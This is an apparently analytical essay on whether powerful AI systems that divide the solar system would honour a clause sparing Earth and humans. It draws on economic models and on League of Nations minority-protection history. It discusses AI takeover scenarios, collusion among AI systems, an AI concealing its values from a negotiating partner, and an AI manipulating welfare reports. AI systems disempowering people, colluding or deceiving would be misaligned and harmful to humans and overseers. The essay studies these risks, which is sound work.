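Salib and Goldstein's model starts without trade. Humans and AI systems each choose whether to attack, meaning to destroy or permanently disempower the other side. If neither attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one does, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing, and if both do, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack. Salib and Goldstein then give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries. Each exchange of goods is worth 3 to each side, and the two can go on trading until one attacks. After 1,667 exchanges, each has gained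 more than 5,000, so a long future of trade is worth more than a surprise attack.

Salib and Goldstein's illustrative numbers leave out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones. They write that including it would generally just require more exchanges, but that holds only for a very patient party. If A values each exchange at 99.9% of the one before, an endless series of exchanges is worth 3,000 to A, and A does better by attacking.

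Humans also need something to sell. Once they have sold their land and machines, they have only their work, and AI systems may do every job better. Salib and Goldstein reply with comparative advantage. A tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, while an accountant needs a full hour and charges $300. The lawyer still hires the accountant, because she can earn $500 in that half hour. In the same way, an AI with the goal of finding prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers, since it could use the chips needed for that job to find more primes.

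The argument for trading with humans works if the AI is short of chips, which people don't need to live. If it is short of energy, people are using up what it lacks, and Salib and Goldstein accept that it would do better to seize the power supply and let them starve. They also limit their argument to moderately powerful systems, roughly at human level but possibly well above or below it. They think an AI would have to be very powerful before trade with humans stopped being worthwhile, but they agree that such an AI is possible.

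Mohseni replies that comparative advantage shows only that human help is worth something, not that it is worth enough to meet human needs. Suppose A could produce 97% as much without humans as with them. A will then give them at most 3% of the resources in return for their help. If they need 5% to live as well as they did before AI, trade will not provide enough. Horses always had a comparative advantage in some job, but their work was not always worth the cost of feeding them. Mohseni notes that the United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

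Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, asks what might restrain an AI from stealing from humans once it is too strong for a government to punish. If humans can flee to a rival AI, the local one has to take less to keep them. If they cannot flee, the AI still loses future income by ruining them. For example, it might choose between taking 40 units every year and taking 100 this year but only 10 a year afterward, because people would have little left to work with. Taking 40 every year is better for the AI if it values next year's income at more than two-thirds of this year's. Even an AI with only one chance to take anything cannot steal goods that don't exist yet, so if humans produce only what they need to survive, it has to pay in advance for anything more.

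All of this depends on the AI wanting what humans produce. Thompson's AI needs zinc, which it can buy, steal, tax or ignore, but it never removes the miners and mines the zinc itself. Thompson also considers a self-sufficient AI that has no use for human goods. He argues that it would have little reason to steal, but that its projects might do great harm as a side effect, and that humans might then pay it to be more careful. It is hard to see what humans could pay with if the AI doesn't want anything they produce.

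An agreement between A and B could also stop humans from leaving one for the other. Thompson lists collusion among AI systems as one way humans might become trapped, and a treaty dividing the solar system could easily include a promise not to take in each other's humans. Even without collusion, Mohseni shows that rival AI systems will offer humans no more for their help than it is worth to them. If it is worth nothing to either system, competition between them will not improve the offer.

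The second premise is probably false for as long as AI systems need people to run power stations and chip factories. An agreement reached in that period could include terms that humans received in exchange for their work. The premise is more plausible for systems that can divide up the solar system, but even then, nobody has shown that the need for humans must end, and Mohseni assumes that it will.

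Humans might also keep the ability to do damage. Salib and Goldstein mention an automatic system, like Russia's "Dead Hand" for launching nuclear weapons, that would destroy valuable resources after an AI takeover. Mohseni also counts such threats as leverage, but the same damage matters less to an AI that produces more.

### Why A or B might want the clause anyway

If humans have no leverage, the clause has to come from A or B. The most obvious reason would be that one of them values human welfare. The clause then lasts as long as that value does, and the value can fail in several ways. For example, A may have learned to care about a measurement of welfare instead of welfare itself. If it cares about how satisfied people report being, it might drop the Earth clause and manipulate the reports instead.

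Copying creates another problem. If A is a population of copies and variants, the variants that give resources away grow more slowly than those that keep everything. Mohseni calculates how much policing it takes to stop the selfish variants from spreading. If caring variants leave 10% of their resources to humans, and monitors catch half of the selfish ones, the monitors have to confiscate at least 20% of what each variant they catch holds.

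Even if A and B both care about humans, the one that cares less may add nothing to what humans receive. Each would rather the other gave, and in Mohseni's model an AI gives nothing until every AI that cares more has given all it has.

A could also ask for the clause because the people it answers to want it included. Those people decide whom the clause covers. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, Elara-3 bargains for the United States and its allies, which leaves out Brazilians and Chinese people. In one of Mohseni's calculated examples, a small group controls the chips that the AI depends on. That group stays better off than before AI until the AI is nearly independent, while everyone else comes to depend on the AI's goodwill much earlier. The clause disappears if A stops obeying the people it answers to, or if they trade the clause for something they prefer, such as a larger share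 of space for themselves.

Rivals sometimes protect a place because neither wants the other to have it. In 1896 Britain, which ruled Burma, and France, which ruled Indochina, agreed that neither would send troops into central Siam without the other's consent. Siam was not a party to the agreement. Central Siam stayed independent, but over the next thirteen years France and Britain took outlying Siamese territories that the agreement did not cover. AI systems A and B might similarly keep off the Earth so that neither could use it as a base. They would lose that reason once one had beaten the other, or once the contest had moved to the asteroids and a base on Earth no longer mattered. It would also give humans little protection if they became a nuisance, because A and B could agree to remove them and still keep the Earth neutral.

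The remaining possibility is that A and B spare humans because they would give up almost nothing by doing so. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The delay would probably lose the AI well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually use. But the same analysis holds that the expansion would kill everyone if the AI had no motive at all to prevent those deaths.

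Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar calculation in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) republished from Twitter. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would give up about 0.000000045% of the energy it could collect by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77.18 of his $170 billion, which Arnault could easily afford but would refuse to give.

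The small share of resources needed to spare humans therefore doesn't give an AI a motive to do so, though it allows a weak motive to be enough. Even a small share can be a large loss to the AI in absolute terms. Mohseni considers an AI that has an insatiable goal and gets more out of each unit of resources as it becomes more capable. In his model, humans living as well as they did before AI count for 0.63 units of welfare. Suppose that they need 1% of all resources for this. If using all resources would add 100 units to the AI's own goal, it gives up 1 unit by sparing humans, and will do so only if at least 61% of its concern is for them. If using all resources would add 10,000 units, it gives up 100, and the required share of concern rises to 99.4%. These percentages depend on the units of measurement, but in any units they approach 100% as the AI becomes more capable. They stop rising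 if the AI's goal can be satisfied, such as finding a fixed number of primes.

Competition can also make a small sacrifice matter. A month's delay is negligible compared with the long future of the universe, but A may be unable to accept it if B would use the month to get ahead. Each system might then be willing to spare the Earth only if the other did too, which gives them a good reason to write an Earth clause rather than rely on each system's restraint. That reason lasts only as long as the rivalry. Afterward, the sacrifice is small again, and whether the Earth is spared depends on whether the surviving system has any motive to make it.

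### Who pays for the humans' share

The author's own small model shows how a clause based on one party's concern for humans would affect the rest of the deal. Two AI systems, A and B, have 100 units of resources to divide, and both get nothing if talks fail. B values only the units it keeps. A values its own units plus k·ln(1+h), where h is the number of units that go to humans and k measures how much A cares about them. The logarithm means that each additional unit for humans matters less to A than the last. A and B settle on the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximizes the product of their gains.

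When one more unit moves from A to humans, A loses 1 and gains k/(1+h). The humans' share therefore grows until k/(1+h) = 1, or h = k − 1. If k is 1 or less, A has no net gain from moving even the first unit, so humans get nothing.

With k = 11, humans get 10 units, which A values at 11 × ln 11, or about 26.4. That is 16.4 more than the two systems give up, so the deal is worth 116.4 to them in total, and the Nash solution gives each half, or 58.2. B gets its half entirely in resources. A gets 31.8 in resources and 26.4 in the value it places on the humans' share.

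| Case | Humans | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A does not care about humans | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| k = 11 | 10 | 31.8 | 58.2 |
| k = 11, and B has 70% of the bargaining power | 10 | 8.5 | 81.5 |
| k = 11, and failed talks would cost A 10 units | 10 | 26.8 | 63.2 |
| k = 24 | 23 | 0.4 | 76.6 |

A gives up 18.2 units compared with an even split. Humans receive 10 of these, and B receives the other 8.2 just for agreeing. When A wants something beyond its own share, an agreement is worth more to A, so B can demand a larger share in return for agreeing. The footballer's club can do the same when it hears about the brother.

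The amount humans receive depends only on A's values. It stays at 10 units when B has most of the bargaining power, because A absorbs the whole loss. It also stays at 10 if the systems have 1,000 units to divide instead of 100, so growth alone doesn't give humans more here. The formula stops working when k is slightly above 24, because A then has nothing of its own left to give up.

The amount of resources needed to help humans also matters. If A and B could provide each unit of human benefit using 0.01 units of resources, A would want to help whenever k was above 0.01. A system with k = 0.5, which gives humans nothing in the original example, would then give them 49 units of benefit using less than half a unit of resources. If k were zero, it would still give them nothing, however few resources were needed.

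Elara-3 also gets a worse deal because it cares about people. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of a successful takeover at only 10% shortly before the talks, yet they get 75% of space because Elara-3 is so anxious to avoid a war.

Unlike A in the basic example, which loses ground because of what it wants from an agreement, Elara-3 loses ground because it fears what would happen without one. The fourth row of the table adds that fear to the example by assuming that failed talks would lead to fighting and that the human deaths would be as bad for A as losing 10 units. A's own share falls by another 5 units, all of which go to B. A's concern for humans therefore gives B a reason to threaten them and to make the threat worse.

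The model assumes that the parties will reach an agreement, but they might instead lock in incompatible demands. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, one side insists on half of the resource and the other on 70%, so each falls back on whatever it had planned to do without a deal. The model also leaves out commitments, which could change whose share the humans' 10 units come from. If A could show B that it had bound itself never to accept less than 50 units, B might have to accept 40 and let humans have their 10, but B could make a similar commitment first. Finally, the model doesn't cover a party that wants humans gone, or the possibility that A or B would break its promises.

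It also assumes that B knows how much A cares. If A could hide this, it would agree to an even split, then give humans 10 of its 50 units. It would keep 40 instead of 31.8, and humans would be just as well off. An AI that cares about humans may therefore prefer not to mention them in the negotiations, in which case the agreement will contain no promise for them.

That only works if A can help humans out of its own share. In the model, one unit is as good as another, but the Earth is a particular place, and A cannot protect it from B by giving humans some of its own asteroids. If B might want the Earth, A has to ask B to leave it alone, and asking reveals how much A cares.

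## Who could complain of a breach

Suppose AI system B promises AI system A to leave the Earth alone, and years later starts mining in Siberia. A can complain, because B made the promise to A. Humans can complain only if A and B have given them standing, the power to bring a complaint that the deciding body must take up. The governments that wrote the minority treaties had the same choice, and they reserved standing for themselves. A mistreated minority could write to the League of Nations, but only governments could bring a case.

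### The states that made promises

After the First World War, the victors redrew the borders of central and eastern Europe. They recognised Poland and Czechoslovakia as new states and greatly enlarged Romania and Serbia. The new borders left many Germans in Poland and many Hungarians in Romania. The United Nations study *The International Protection of Minorities Under the League of Nations* (1947) lists seventeen states and territories that took on obligations towards minorities, from the Åland Islands in the Baltic to Iraq.

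| How the obligation arose | States and territories |
|---|---|
| Treaty between the victors and a new or enlarged state | Czechoslovakia, Greece, Poland, Romania, Yugoslavia |
| Peace treaty with a defeated state | Austria, Bulgaria, Hungary, Turkey |
| Declaration to the League's Council | Albania, Estonia, Finland (for the Åland Islands), Iraq, Latvia, Lithuania |
| Special convention | Danzig, Germany (for part of Upper Silesia) |

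The new and enlarged states accepted these obligations as a condition of receiving their territory. Georges Clemenceau, the French prime minister, explained this to Poland in a letter reproduced in *Protection of Minorities* (1930), a chapter of the League Secretariat's history of the League's first ten years. He wrote that Poland owed its independence to the victors and would depend on their strength to keep its new lands, so they had a duty to secure guarantees for the people living there. The defeated states had little choice. Albania, the Baltic states and Iraq had to make similar promises to join the League, a condition set by its Council, on which the great powers had permanent seats.

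Shinohara (2015) points out in *The League of Nations and the Minorities Issue* that Italy also gained German and Slavic inhabitants but, as one of the victors, made no promises about their treatment. Germany was the only great power with minority obligations, and these covered one region for fifteen years. A minority's protection therefore depended more on whether its government had needed something from the victors than on how much danger the minority was in.

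The minorities had little to offer in return. According to Szalayné Sándor's *International Law in the Service of the Protection of Minorities*, the politicians in Paris wanted to secure the new borders and prevent another war, and they hoped that minorities who felt safe would eventually assimilate. Jewish organisations from America and eastern Europe had asked for more, including national autonomy. The conference dropped that idea, partly because it feared creating a state within a state.

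The Polish treaty of 28 June 1919 was the model for the others. Poland promised life, liberty and freedom of religion to everybody living there, and equal civil and political rights to all its nationals. Minorities could run their own schools and charities at their own expense. Where they made up "a considerable proportion" of a town or district, state primary schools had to teach their children in their own language. There they were also entitled to a fair share of public money for education, religion and charity. Some groups got special terms, such as Poland's promise not to hold elections on a Saturday and Czechoslovakia's promise of self-government to the Ruthenes south of the Carpathians.

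The League guaranteed less than Poland had promised, because its guarantee covered the treaty's terms only "so far as they affect persons belonging to racial, religious or linguistic minorities". If Poland unlawfully imprisoned an ethnic Pole, it broke the same promise of liberty as it would have by unlawfully imprisoning a German, but the League had no role. Persecution for belonging to a political party did not itself bring someone under the guarantee either. A and B could similarly promise to spare all human property but set up a complaints procedure only for the property of one group.

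### Promises owed to other governments

According to the United Nations study, a state that signed a minority treaty owed its obligations to the other parties, and a state that made a declaration owed them to the League. The minorities enjoyed the benefits but had no legal claim to them. The study calls the other governments the "beneficiaries" of the obligations, but in the terms used for the Earth clause, those governments were promisees and the minorities were third-party beneficiaries. Szalayné Sándor adds that one might even call the minorities objects of the obligations.

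Shinohara recounts that negotiators in Paris discussed whether members of a minority should be able to complain to the League themselves, but the great powers refused to give minorities legal personality. Earlier treaties had left enforcement to the great powers, with poor results. Romania, for example, promised in 1878 not to discriminate by religion but kept denying citizenship to Jews, and the other signatories took no effective action. Clemenceau told the Poles that the old system had also let great powers meddle in other countries for political purposes. Making the League the guarantor was meant to fix both problems.

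Article 12 of the Polish treaty set out how the guarantee would work:

1. Poland accepted that its promises to minorities were "obligations of international concern" under the League's guarantee, and that nobody could modify them without the assent of a majority of the Council.
2. Any member of the Council could bring a breach, or the danger of one, to the Council's attention. The Council could then take whatever action it thought "proper and effective".
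3. If Poland and a Council member disagreed about the law or the facts, that member could take the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice in The Hague, whose decision would be final.

Both ways of complaining began with a government, usually one with a seat on the Council. When Albania was preparing its declaration, Greece asked for the right to report Albanian breaches. The Council refused because the other treaties gave no such right to a neighbour outside the Council. In December 1923 Albania accused Greece of expelling Muslims from Epirus and taking their property, relying on a general article of the League's Covenant instead of the Greek minority treaty. According to Shinohara, a Council committee replied that the treaties confined such matters to the minority, its government and the League, so that states would not interfere in each other's affairs. The committee allowed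 for exceptions in emergencies. Albania objected that the people being expelled were too weak to protect themselves by negotiating with the Greek government.

The committee had a serious reason to be cautious, since a neighbour that speaks for a minority may want the minority's land. But a government with no interest in the minority has little reason to speak. Arthur Balfour, the British representative, saw this problem when the Council discussed its new duties in October 1920. He said that to protect a minority, some member would have to accuse another state. That was an unpleasant task, and no Council member ever used its individual right to open a case before the Council.

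Members made slightly more use of the Court. Germany took Poland there three times over the German minority and obtained one judgment, on schools, in 1928. It withdrew the other two cases in 1933, the year it announced that it was leaving the League. No other government brought a minority case of this kind, though the Council asked the Court for five advisory opinions. The minorities could not bring cases because the Court heard only states. Germany, the only government willing to sue, was the minority's kin state, meaning that its majority shared the minority's language and descent. It also wanted territory back from Poland.

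### What happened to a petition

Since no government wanted to be the accuser, the Council needed another way to learn of breaches, and it created a petition procedure that the treaties do not mention. Stone (1932), in *Procedure Under the Minorities Treaties*, notes that the Council made almost all of the rules on petitions, and on the committees that examined them, by its own resolutions. In October 1920 it adopted a report by the Italian representative, Tommaso Tittoni, which allowed minorities to send petitions but treated them only as information, so a petition could not put a matter before the Council.

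By 1925 the procedure had taken the following form.

1. Any person, association or government could write to the League about the treatment of a minority, and the writer did not need to belong to it.
2. The League's Secretary-General checked five conditions. The petition had to concern protection under the treaties, and could not ask for the minority's political separation from the state. It could not come from an anonymous or unreliable source or use violent language, and it had to contain something that a recent petition had not already raised.
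3. If the petition passed, the Secretary-General sent it to the accused government, which had three weeks to say whether it would comment and two months to do so. The government could also dispute the decision to accept the petition.
4. The Council's members received the petition along with the government's reply. The Council's President chose two colleagues to examine it with him. Representatives of the accused state, its neighbours and the minority's kin state could not serve on this Committee of Three.
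5. The committee met in private. It could drop the matter, negotiate informally with the government, or put the case on the Council's agenda.
6. The Council debated the case in public. The accused state sat as a member, and a resolution needed the agreement of every member, including the accused.

The committees partly solved Balfour's problem. Three governments could raise a case together after examining a petition, so none had to be the lone accuser. Poland objected that the treaty gave this right to individual Council members, not to a committee. The Permanent Court rejected the objection in 1923 because Council members had signed the committee's report, and it did not matter that they also formed a committee.

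Petitioners had very little part in the process. They never spoke before a committee or the Council, which regarded only the accused state as a party, though governments could sometimes explain themselves to a committee in person. No committee ever visited the place in dispute, and a proposal to hold local inquiries had failed in the Assembly, where all the League's members met. Usually nobody told the petitioner what a committee had decided. In 1929 the Council recommended that committees consider publishing their results, but only if the accused government consented.

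Austen Chamberlain, the British foreign secretary, defended the committees' secrecy by comparing a committee to a confessional, where a government could admit a fault and then present the remedy at home as its own idea. *Protection of Minorities* reports that some governments satisfied a petitioner before the committee had begun its examination. The committees also considered whether a minority had been loyal and whether its government had been tolerant, so the strength of a complaint could depend on the behaviour of people who had not written it.

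If a case reached the Council, one member, called the rapporteur, tried to find a solution that the accused state would accept. The accused state had a vote, so in practice the Council could not give it orders, although the wording of Article 12 suggested it could. The Council could add publicity and pressure from the great powers, which mattered to small states. If a government then broke its word, the minority could start again with a new petition.

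### The petitions in numbers

The League published yearly statistics from 1929. The United Nations study gives these figures for years running from June to May:

| Year | Received | Receivable |
|---|---|---|
| 1929–30 | 57 | 31 |
| 1930–31 | 204 | 73 |
| 1931–32 | 101 | 80 |
| 1932–33 | 57 | 37 |
| 1933–34 | 68 | 50 |
| 1934–35 | 46 | 35 |
| 1935–36 | 19 | 13 |
| 1936–37 | 15 | 8 |
| 1937–38 | 14 | 10 |
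| 1938–39 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 585 | 338 |

Records for the 1920s are less exact. *Protection of Minorities* counts about 350 petitions from 1921 until it went to press in 1930, excluding those from Upper Silesia. The League rejected about half, and the Council settled only fifteen. The British Foreign Secretary, Arthur Henderson, gave a lower figure in April 1931, when he told Parliament that the Council had decided eight petitions under the ordinary procedure (Hansard 1931). The two sources may have counted petitions about the same grievance differently. Stephen Krasner and Daniel Froats, whom Shinohara cites, count 473 petitions for 1921 to 1938, of which 203 concerned Poland and 73 Romania. That is far below the other figures combined, so they probably counted only petitions that the League accepted.

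In July 1937 Anthony Eden, by then Foreign Secretary, gave Parliament the results of petitions for 1932 to 1936 (Hansard, 1937). Of 122 receivable petitions, excluding supplementary ones, only 16 reached the Council's agenda. Of the 105 that the League had finished with, it closed about two-thirds because nobody had established a breach. In the other third, petitioners received "some form of satisfaction". This success rate is hard to judge because Eden did not say how much satisfaction they got, and the committees that found no breach had never heard a petitioner speak.

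Petitions then almost stopped. In the twelve months to May 1939 the League received four from the whole of Europe and accepted one. Minorities still had reason to complain. In 1938 Hungary passed a law limiting Jews' access to jobs, and Romania began stripping many Jews of their citizenship, though both states had promised equal treatment.

The peak in 1930–31 makes the fall in petitions look larger than it was. The League rejected 131 of the 204 petitions it received that year, and some petitions in these years failed only because they repeated others. The number of receivable petitions rose from 73 to 80 the following year, then fell to 37.

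Politics probably explains much of the later fall in receivable petitions, from 50 in 1933–34 to 13 two years later. Germany, which had backed many of the complaints against Poland, announced in October 1933 that it was leaving the League. In September 1934 Poland said it would stop cooperating with international supervision of its minority obligations until every state accepted the same ones. If Krasner and Froats are right, Poland had been the subject of more than two-fifths of all petitions. But these events cannot explain the drop from 80 to 37, which came before both.

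Petitioners may also have lost faith in the procedure. The Council's 1929 reforms could have raised their hopes, and petitions surged soon afterwards. By 1932 they would have seen that the committees still worked in secret and that few cases reached the Council. This is a guess, but it fits the early drop better than the diplomatic explanation does. Overwork at the League is an unlikely explanation, because in 1935–36 the League finished examining 51 petitions, nearly three times as many as it received. Whatever the causes, the fall in complaints is not evidence that governments were keeping their promises.

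### Upper Silesia

Minorities in Upper Silesia could petition the Council directly. Germany and Poland had both claimed this industrial area and divided it, and in May 1922 they signed a convention to protect the minorities on each side of the new border. A member of a minority could complain to a local minorities office, then to the president of a mixed commission, and then to the Council. Article 147 also allowed direct petitions to the Council, which, according to Chałupczak (2012), people could use to challenge laws and court judgments.

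Direct access greatly increased the number of Council decisions. Henderson's answer of 1931 mentioned 32 petitions from Upper Silesia, besides the eight ordinary ones. Upper Silesia had therefore produced four times as many decisions as the rest of the system, or about twice as many if the Secretariat's count of fifteen is right.

It also filled the Council's agenda with small disputes. In December 1928 the Council had nine Upper Silesian petitions to consider, many about individual schools or properties. The Polish foreign minister, August Zaleski, complained that German organisations were swamping the Council with unimportant matters instead of looking for local solutions. His German counterpart, Gustav Stresemann, banged the table and asked whether Zaleski wanted a war of words. Shinohara thinks petitions had by then become a form of propaganda, and that Germany saw them as a peaceful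 way to work towards recovering lost land. In April 1929 the two governments agreed to improve the local procedure and let the Council's rapporteur choose which petitions the Council would discuss, subject to his colleagues' approval.

The most famous Upper Silesian petition was against Germany. In May 1933 Franz Bernheim, a Jew who had recently lived in German Upper Silesia, complained that the new Nazi government's anti-Jewish laws violated the 1922 convention. According to the British government's summary in Hansard (1933), the convention protected all German nationals in the area, whatever their race, language or religion. The Council considered the petition on 30 May, along with a report by its rapporteur, Seán Lester of the Irish Free State.

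Germany did not defend the laws. According to Eden's answer to Parliament that July (Hansard, 1933), the German representative assured the Council that domestic legislation could not affect international obligations. The representative said that any breaches were due to junior officials misunderstanding the law, and that the government would correct their mistakes. The Council then adopted Lester's report, with Germany and Italy abstaining, according to JTA's *Jews Score Complete Victory over Germany as League Council Adopts Lester Report*. Yad Vashem, the Holocaust memorial institution in Jerusalem, records that in September Germany announced it was cancelling all anti-Jewish laws in Upper Silesia.

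This success was real but limited to Upper Silesia. The French representative, René Massigli, told the Council that the public would not be satisfied with a remedy for Upper Silesia alone, but that legally the Council could decide nothing else. Germany had made no promise about Jews in Berlin or Munich. A Dr Perl of Hindenburg later sent another petition, alleging that Germany was again violating Jewish rights in Upper Silesia, as JTA reported in *League Group Gets Silesian Jews Plea Against Hitlerites*. *Legal situation of the Jewish minority*, a study of Upper Silesia, the Saar and Danzig in the 1930s, concludes that Jews often petitioned the League, with little impact.

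The protection also expired in 1937. Yad Vashem dates the expiry to May, fifteen years after the signing. The Jewish Virtual Library's *The Bernheim Petition* gives the exact date of 15 July and describes Jews in Upper Silesia as keeping equal rights until then. The United Nations study gives 1935, which must be a mistake, since it also says the convention was to last fifteen years from 1922. JTA's *Nuremberg Laws Not to Be Applied in Upper Silesia* (1935) shows the convention still in force that November, two months after Germany had adopted the Nuremberg Laws elsewhere. Once the convention expired, Jews in Upper Silesia had no special protection, and later petitioners could not cite it as Bernheim had.

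### Treaties that give rights to individuals

The drafters of the minority treaties chose to withhold a legal claim. States can also agree to give individuals rights, as the Permanent Court explained in its 1928 advisory opinion on the courts of Danzig. Danzig was a self-governing city under League protection, and Poland ran most of its railways. The two governments had made an agreement about the employment of railway staff who passed into Polish service. When some of these workers sued the Polish railway administration in Danzig's courts over money they said it owed them, Poland argued that the agreement bound only the two governments.

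The Court accepted that an international agreement does not automatically create rights for private people. But it held that governments can intend to adopt rules that give individuals rights, and that national courts can then enforce those rights. It found that Danzig and Poland had intended this, so the workers could sue. Like the test in American contract law, this one depends on what the parties intended.

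The minority treaties contained a hint of the same idea. In Article 1 of its treaty, Poland agreed to treat its main promises to minorities as fundamental laws that no other law could override. Szalayné Sándor suggests that this could have worked as a domestic guarantee if Poland had had a court with the power to review legislation. Poland had no such court, so individuals could not ask a judge to strike down laws that broke those promises.

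A later case shows the difference between having a right and having standing. Police in Arizona arrested two German brothers, Karl and Walter LaGrand, in 1982 after a killing during a bank robbery. The authorities did not tell the brothers that they could ask the German consulate for help, as the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations required, and Arizona executed both men in early 1999. The day before Walter died, Germany sued the United States in the International Court of Justice, the Permanent Court's successor.

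The United States argued that the right to consular help belonged to states, even if individuals benefited from it. In 2001 the Court disagreed. The convention requires officials to inform a detained person of "his rights", and the Court read those words literally. It held that the United States had wronged the two brothers as well as Germany. But only states can sue in that court, so Germany brought the case. If Germany had decided not to sue, to avoid a dispute with the United States, the brothers would have had the same right but nobody to argue for it there.

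A and B could write into their agreement that every human has a right to an undisturbed Earth, but humans would then be in the LaGrands' position, depending on B to bring a case against A. The Danzig workers were better off because they could take the railway to a court that had the power to rule against it. A and B could likewise let humans sue in human courts. This would help if A kept money or machines where those courts could seize them, but a judgment from a court in Geneva would not by itself remove A's mining equipment from Siberia.

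### Complaints under the Earth clause

If only A and B have standing, only B can complain when A breaks the clause. If both break it, perhaps by dividing up the metal under the Arctic, no one is left to complain.

B may have good reasons not to complain even when it is innocent. A complaint could damage a profitable relationship or lead A to examine B's conduct. The League's Council had at least eight members, and any of them could have complained, but none ever did so alone. Committees of Three let them share the blame for complaining, but an agreement between two parties has no neutral members to form such a committee. Adding AI systems C and D to the agreement would help, provided they did not all want to mine the Earth.

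B could also be too eager to complain. It might take up human grievances to weaken a rival or prepare a claim to what the rival holds, as Germany did with the grievances of Germans in Poland. Some of the complaints would be true, and humans might welcome the help, but A could then start treating every human who complains as B's agent. *Protection of Minorities* gives this risk as a reason for having minorities write to the League instead of to a friendly power, since their own government might see a direct appeal abroad as a hostile act. Humans would be safer writing to a body that A and B had set up together.

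The League described petitions as a source of information, but humans might have nothing new to tell A or B, which could watch the Earth closely enough to notice a new mine before any human did. Some facts would be harder to observe. A satellite image can show that A has built a factory on a farm, but not whether the farmer agreed to sell. Under a clause about human property, that consent may decide whether A has breached the agreement. Still, A and B would probably have the records of most sales, so a petition would seldom give them new information.

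The League's experience suggests that petitions informed the League and also obliged it to act. The Secretariat's Minorities Section must often have known about a grievance before a petition arrived, since it regularly received some twenty newspapers from the countries concerned, produced a weekly summary, met visiting members of minorities and travelled when governments invited it. Yet in practice every ordinary case began with a petition, because the Secretary-General had to send a receivable petition to the government and three members of the Council had to examine it. A government that stayed silent left the complaint unanswered in front of the whole Council.

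A human petition could have the same use even if A and B already knew every fact in it, depending on what the agreement required B to do next. If B had to answer within thirty days and give reasons for any decision not to accuse A, it could no longer simply ignore a breach. Without any such requirement, B could delete the petition. The League needed filters partly because a small staff had to read everything, whereas AI systems could read petitions from eight billion people. A and B might keep some filters for other reasons, such as refusing any petition that asked B to expel A from the solar system.

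Even if humans could complain directly, A could veto a finding that it had broken its promise if the body deciding the complaint had two members and both had to agree. The accused state had the same veto on the Council. The Upper Silesians, who had direct access, obtained many more decisions than other minorities, but the accused government could still have vetoed those decisions, and in Bernheim's case Germany chose to abstain.

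A and B might do better to remove the need for an accuser. In 1929 Germany proposed a permanent committee that would follow the condition of minorities without waiting for a complaint. A Council committee rejected the idea because the treaties allowed the Council to act only after a member had reported a breach or the danger of one. A and B could instead build a third system to watch the Earth, as the AI systems in the AI Futures Project's stories build Consensus-1, and instruct it to open a case whenever it detects a breach, even if neither of them wants one. It would not depend on B or a human being willing to complain, but it would miss any breach it had not been built to recognise.

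## Who would decide what the promise means

A complaint about the Earth clause succeeds only if somebody decides that the clause forbids what A or B has done, and the wording may not make that clear. "Leave the Earth and human property alone" does not mention sunlight, satellite orbits, waste heat from factories in space, people who have copied their minds into computers, or people not yet born. A and B could accept every word and still disagree about all of these. The clause's interpreter could therefore matter more to humans than its author.

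### Two disputes with no human present

Suppose A surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, about as far out as Mercury. A leaves a gap so that the Earth gets its usual sunlight, and none of A's machines comes within 90 million kilometres of the planet. The collectors still have to radiate the energy they catch as heat. If they catch almost everything the Sun gives off and radiate it evenly in all directions, the Earth receives about as much energy from the collectors as from the Sun. The temperature at which a planet radiates goes up with the fourth root of the energy it absorbs, so doubling that energy multiplies the temperature by about 1.19. The Earth's would rise from 255 to 303 kelvin, an increase of nearly 50°C.

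B complains that heat from A's collectors is reaching the Earth. A answers that it promised to leave the Earth alone and has not touched it. B replies that heating the Earth is not leaving it alone. Both readings are reasonable. Then A mentions that B is planning collectors too, and that each of them would lose 2% of its energy by steering the heat away from the Earth. B drops the complaint. Both systems now read the clause as allowing A to make the Earth uninhabitable.

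Suppose ten million people have copied their minds into computers, let their bodies die, and moved to an asteroid that they bought beforehand. B wants the asteroid's metal. It argues that the clause protects human property, that a program is not a human, and that the humans who bought the asteroid are dead. A, which sells these uploads their electricity, argues that they are the same people who bought it.

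B has a good reason for its reading, though it sounds callous. Programs are easy to copy. If every copy counts as a human, A could get one friendly upload to make a billion copies, give each a small asteroid, and put much of the asteroid belt beyond B's reach. So A and B compromise by letting existing uploads keep their property and barring later ones from owning anything. That may be fair between A and B, but it is bad for a woman who uploads herself the following week, and neither system had any reason to consult her.

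### Who could do the interpreting

In both disputes, A and B interpreted the clause together. Governments do the same with treaties, and the arrangement suits two parties of equal strength because neither can impose its reading on the other. But humans keep their protection only while A or B would lose something if the clause were read narrowly. The uploads, for example, kept their asteroid because A wanted to keep its customers.

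Each system could instead judge its own promises, but a system that alone decides what its promise requires can hardly break it. Governments sometimes insist on judging their own obligations when the stakes are high. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets a country take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, though a World Trade Organization panel decided in 2019 that it could still review such claims.

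An outside court would have to be independent. A third AI system, C, might serve as the court if it had no solar collectors and did not depend on A or B for anything. A human court would be independent of both systems but not of humans, and A and B would expect it to take the humans' side.

Finally, A and B could build an arbiter, like the jointly designed Consensus-1 in the AI Futures Project's stories. It could follow evidence that no human judge could, and its only interests would be the ones A and B gave it.

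### Whose intention counts

In contract law, the interpreter looks for what the parties meant. English and American judges usually ask what a reasonable person who knew what the parties knew would have taken the words to mean. If both parties understood a word in the same unusual sense, that sense prevails under the American Restatement. Suppose A and B both took "human property" to mean things with a registered owner. A fisherman's unregistered boat would then fall outside the clause, even if he and everyone he knows would have read the clause to cover it.

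This method puts an outsider at a disadvantage. The fisherman's own understanding does not count, because he was not a party to the agreement. The drafts and messages that would show what A and B meant belong to A and B. Under the Restatement, courts also give great weight to how one party repeatedly performs after the agreement is made, if the other knows about it and does not object. If A lets its heat spill onto the Earth for ten years and B keeps quiet, B's silence helps determine what the clause means, even if humans protested every day, because only the parties' objections count.

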